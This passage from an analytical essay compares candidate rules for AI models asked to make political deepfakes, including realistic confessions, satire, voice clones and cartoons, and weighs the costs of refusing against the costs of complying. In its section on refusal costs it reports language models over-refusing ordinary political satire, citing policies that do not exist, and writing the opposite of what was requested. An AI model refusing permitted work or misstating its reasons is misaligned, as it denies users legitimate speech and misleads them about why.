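| B: realistic, absurd musical sketch | Yes | No | Yes, except close to the vote | Yes |
| C: rival's cloned voice reading the rival's real posts | Yes | No | Yes with a fuller label, except close to the vote | Only if listeners can tell it is a staged reading |
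| D: candidate's own message in Spanish | Yes | No | Yes, with evidence of consent | Yes |
| E: fake for a lesson | Yes | No | Yes, with a harmless script | Yes, with an absurd script |
| F: cartoon confession to a bribe | Yes | Yes | Only if the accusation has a public basis | Yes |

Rules 2, 3 and 4 all prohibit request A, but they would give different results if the facts changed. If the governor had pleaded guilty in court and a user wanted a realistic reenactment based on the transcript, Rule 2 would still prohibit the clip because it would be just as realistic. Rules 3 and 4 would probably allow it with a caption naming the transcript, because the confession would no longer be false. If the confession were false but the caption could not be removed, Rule 2 would still prohibit the clip. So would Rule 3, because people who read a warning about John Carter's confession often judged him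 guilty anyway. Under Rule 4, the answer would depend on whether a confession that every viewer knows to be staged still claims anything. If it doesn't, the only reason to refuse request A under Rule 4 is the risk that someone crops out the caption.

Rule 2 has its worst effect on Request B. A sketch of a governor in sequins deceives nobody, so refusing it protects only the governor's control over their likeness and, slightly, the public's trust in recordings. Those are weak reasons to deny voters a joke about someone who governs them. Rule 3 allows the sketch in March but not in late October, when political satire has its largest audience and is most relevant. Its question about timing makes more sense for false claims, which leave the target no time to reply, than for jokes.

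The timing question can also be too lenient. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff in November 2025, about a year before the vote. The early date would have counted in the deepfake's favor, even though a clip released that early can still circulate just before an election. An assistant does better to take extra care when an election is close than to treat a distant one as permission.

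Request C brings out the finest distinctions between the rules. Whether Rule 4 allows it depends on what a listener takes the clip to claim. It is true that the rival wrote the posts, but false that the rival recently read them aloud, and the voice makes that false claim convincing. The NRSC's ad about Talarico made both claims. A notice before every post, giving its date and stating that the voice is artificial, would leave only the true claim and would be much harder to trim off than a single introduction. A user who objects that the notices ruin the effect is showing that they wanted listeners to hear the false claim.

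Requests D and E show that an assistant following Rule 2 would refuse people who do no harm. The rule could include an exception for consent, which most of its defenders would presumably accept. The teacher is easier to help than the table suggests. A lesson on spotting fakes is about lighting, lips and voices, so the governor in the clip could announce something obviously absurd.

Rule 3 is usually more lenient than Rule 2, but it is stricter on Request F. Anyone who objects to false accusations but not to realism should prefer Rule 3's answer. However, that rule would require the assistant to check the factual basis of every political cartoon, which newspaper readers don't expect of cartoonists. Rule 4 allows the cartoon on the theory that readers treat drawings as comment. The jingle accusing Marsha Blackburn of taking money to pass a bill is a difficult case for that theory.

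### What refusals cost

Assistants already refuse many requests for ordinary political criticism. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten language models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders, none of which involved anyone's face or voice. According to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the models refused 14 percent of requests about five countries that allow such criticism, including the United States, and 34 percent of requests about five countries that punish it.

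Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 percent of those about the freer countries and 59 percent of those about the others. Some models cited a policy against criticizing named leaders when asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The researchers could find no such policy. They also point out that a restriction in an underlying model can carry over to every product that other companies build on it, so a poorly designed rule about politicians could block jokes in comedy apps whose makers never chose it.

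The study tested text requests, and a model that refuses too many requests for poems won't necessarily refuse too many for video. It still raises concerns about Rules 3 and 4, because both depend on judgments that these models made inconsistently. Rule 2 requires less judgment, but a model that has learned to refuse realistic depictions of politicians may well refuse cartoons of them too.

Chatbots may also treat parties unequally. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech project at Vanderbilt University found, on what it called anecdotal evidence, that chatbots would generally argue one side of some controversies but not the other, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. A more recent report from The Future of Free Speech found a failure that is harder to notice than a refusal, which at least lets users know to go elsewhere. When researchers at Princeton asked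 models for posts against a given view, some wrote posts supporting it 22 percent of the time.

A rule that an assistant applies evenly would still affect the parties unequally. In May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project traced 70 percent of the AI ads it was tracking to Republican or conservative sponsors and 18 percent to Democratic or liberal ones. After the midterms, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the share from Republican-affiliated groups at 90 percent. Most of those ads weren't fake confessions, so nobody knows how many Rule 2 or Rule 4 would have stopped, but Republicans would have lost more ads than Democrats. Under Rule 1, Democrats would more often be the ones depicted. Neither imbalance shows that a rule is biased. A fairer test of bias is to swap the parties in a request and see whether the answer changes.

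Every rule can disadvantage little-known candidates. An assistant that recognizes politicians by their fame will protect senators but miss someone running for county commissioner. Applying the rule to any real person the user describes as a candidate would help. But small campaigns also gain the most from cheap tools. Brady Smith, a Republican strategist, told Reuters that down-ballot candidates and local party groups can now afford AI. A Senate campaign that can't clone its candidate's voice in Spanish hires a coach or an actor, while a school board candidate has to go without.

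The most common worry about refusing is that scrupulous campaigns will lose to those that use Grok, but the 2026 results give it little support. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists were still learning to use AI after heavy losses, and Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. Many things affect an election, though, and he might have won by more without the fakes. Some operatives also told Axios that voters who catch a campaign manipulating reality may decide that its sponsors are dishonest.

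Assistants also cause harm when they agree too often. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that candidates will have to spend more time answering false narratives. The person in the clip bears that burden without having asked for anything, whereas a user who is refused can usually get most of what they wanted in another form.

### What to offer instead

The right substitute for the governor's confession depends on why the user wants it. If the purpose is ridicule, a drawn caricature works, and it is still recognizably a drawing when people repost it. Campaigns have found workable versions of this, such as a video-game-themed ad, mentioned by Axios, that attacked Michigan's Democratic Senate candidates. Ken Paxton's clip of John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett illustrated a real quotation. According to Paxton's post, reproduced by the Texas Tribune (2026),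 Cornyn had called her his "dance partner". A cartoon could have made the same joke, with the same factual basis, without realistic footage. Crockett's campaign still complained that the clip attacked bipartisanship and not substance, and campaigns ought to be having that sort of argument.

A user who is making a film or a training exercise can have a realistic video of an invented governor with a new name, face and state. The assistant should watch for requests to make this character resemble the real governor, such as by using the same hair and accent and a surname that differs by one letter. A written sketch suits someone who mainly wants the jokes. It works best as obvious comedy with stage directions, because someone could paste a short, serious confession straight into a voice cloner.

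A human impersonator can perform the same sketch, and the user may lose nothing by using one. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. An impersonator costs money, unless a friend will do it. If the user mainly wants to persuade voters that the governor is corrupt, the best substitute may be a plain ad with a narrator and the documents.

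An assistant that refuses should also give its actual reason. If it cites a rule that doesn't exist, the user can't contest the real reason or ask for something else.

In a hypothetical conversation about an invented governor, a user writes, "Make a realistic 20-second video of Governor Ellen Marsh at her desk admitting she took money from a road builder. Keep 'AI-generated' on screen the whole time." The assistant replies, "I won't make realistic footage of her confessing to something I have no evidence she did. The caption helps, but it's easy to crop out, and some people who read it would still think she's guilty. I can make a cartoon of her or write a sketch for an impressionist. Is there a point about the road contracts you want to make?"

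The user answers with a page from a state audit, which found that her brother-in-law's firm had won three contracts without competing bids. "That's better material than a made-up confession," the assistant writes. "How about a cartoon of her cutting a ribbon on a new highway, with the whole family holding the scissors? She says, 'We considered every company at Thanksgiving.' I'd put the audit's title and date at the bottom, and I wouldn't say she took a bribe, because that isn't in the audit." The user likes it but asks whether it could look real. "Not with her face," the assistant replies, "but an impressionist could deliver the line just as well in front of a real road, and I can write the rest of the scene."
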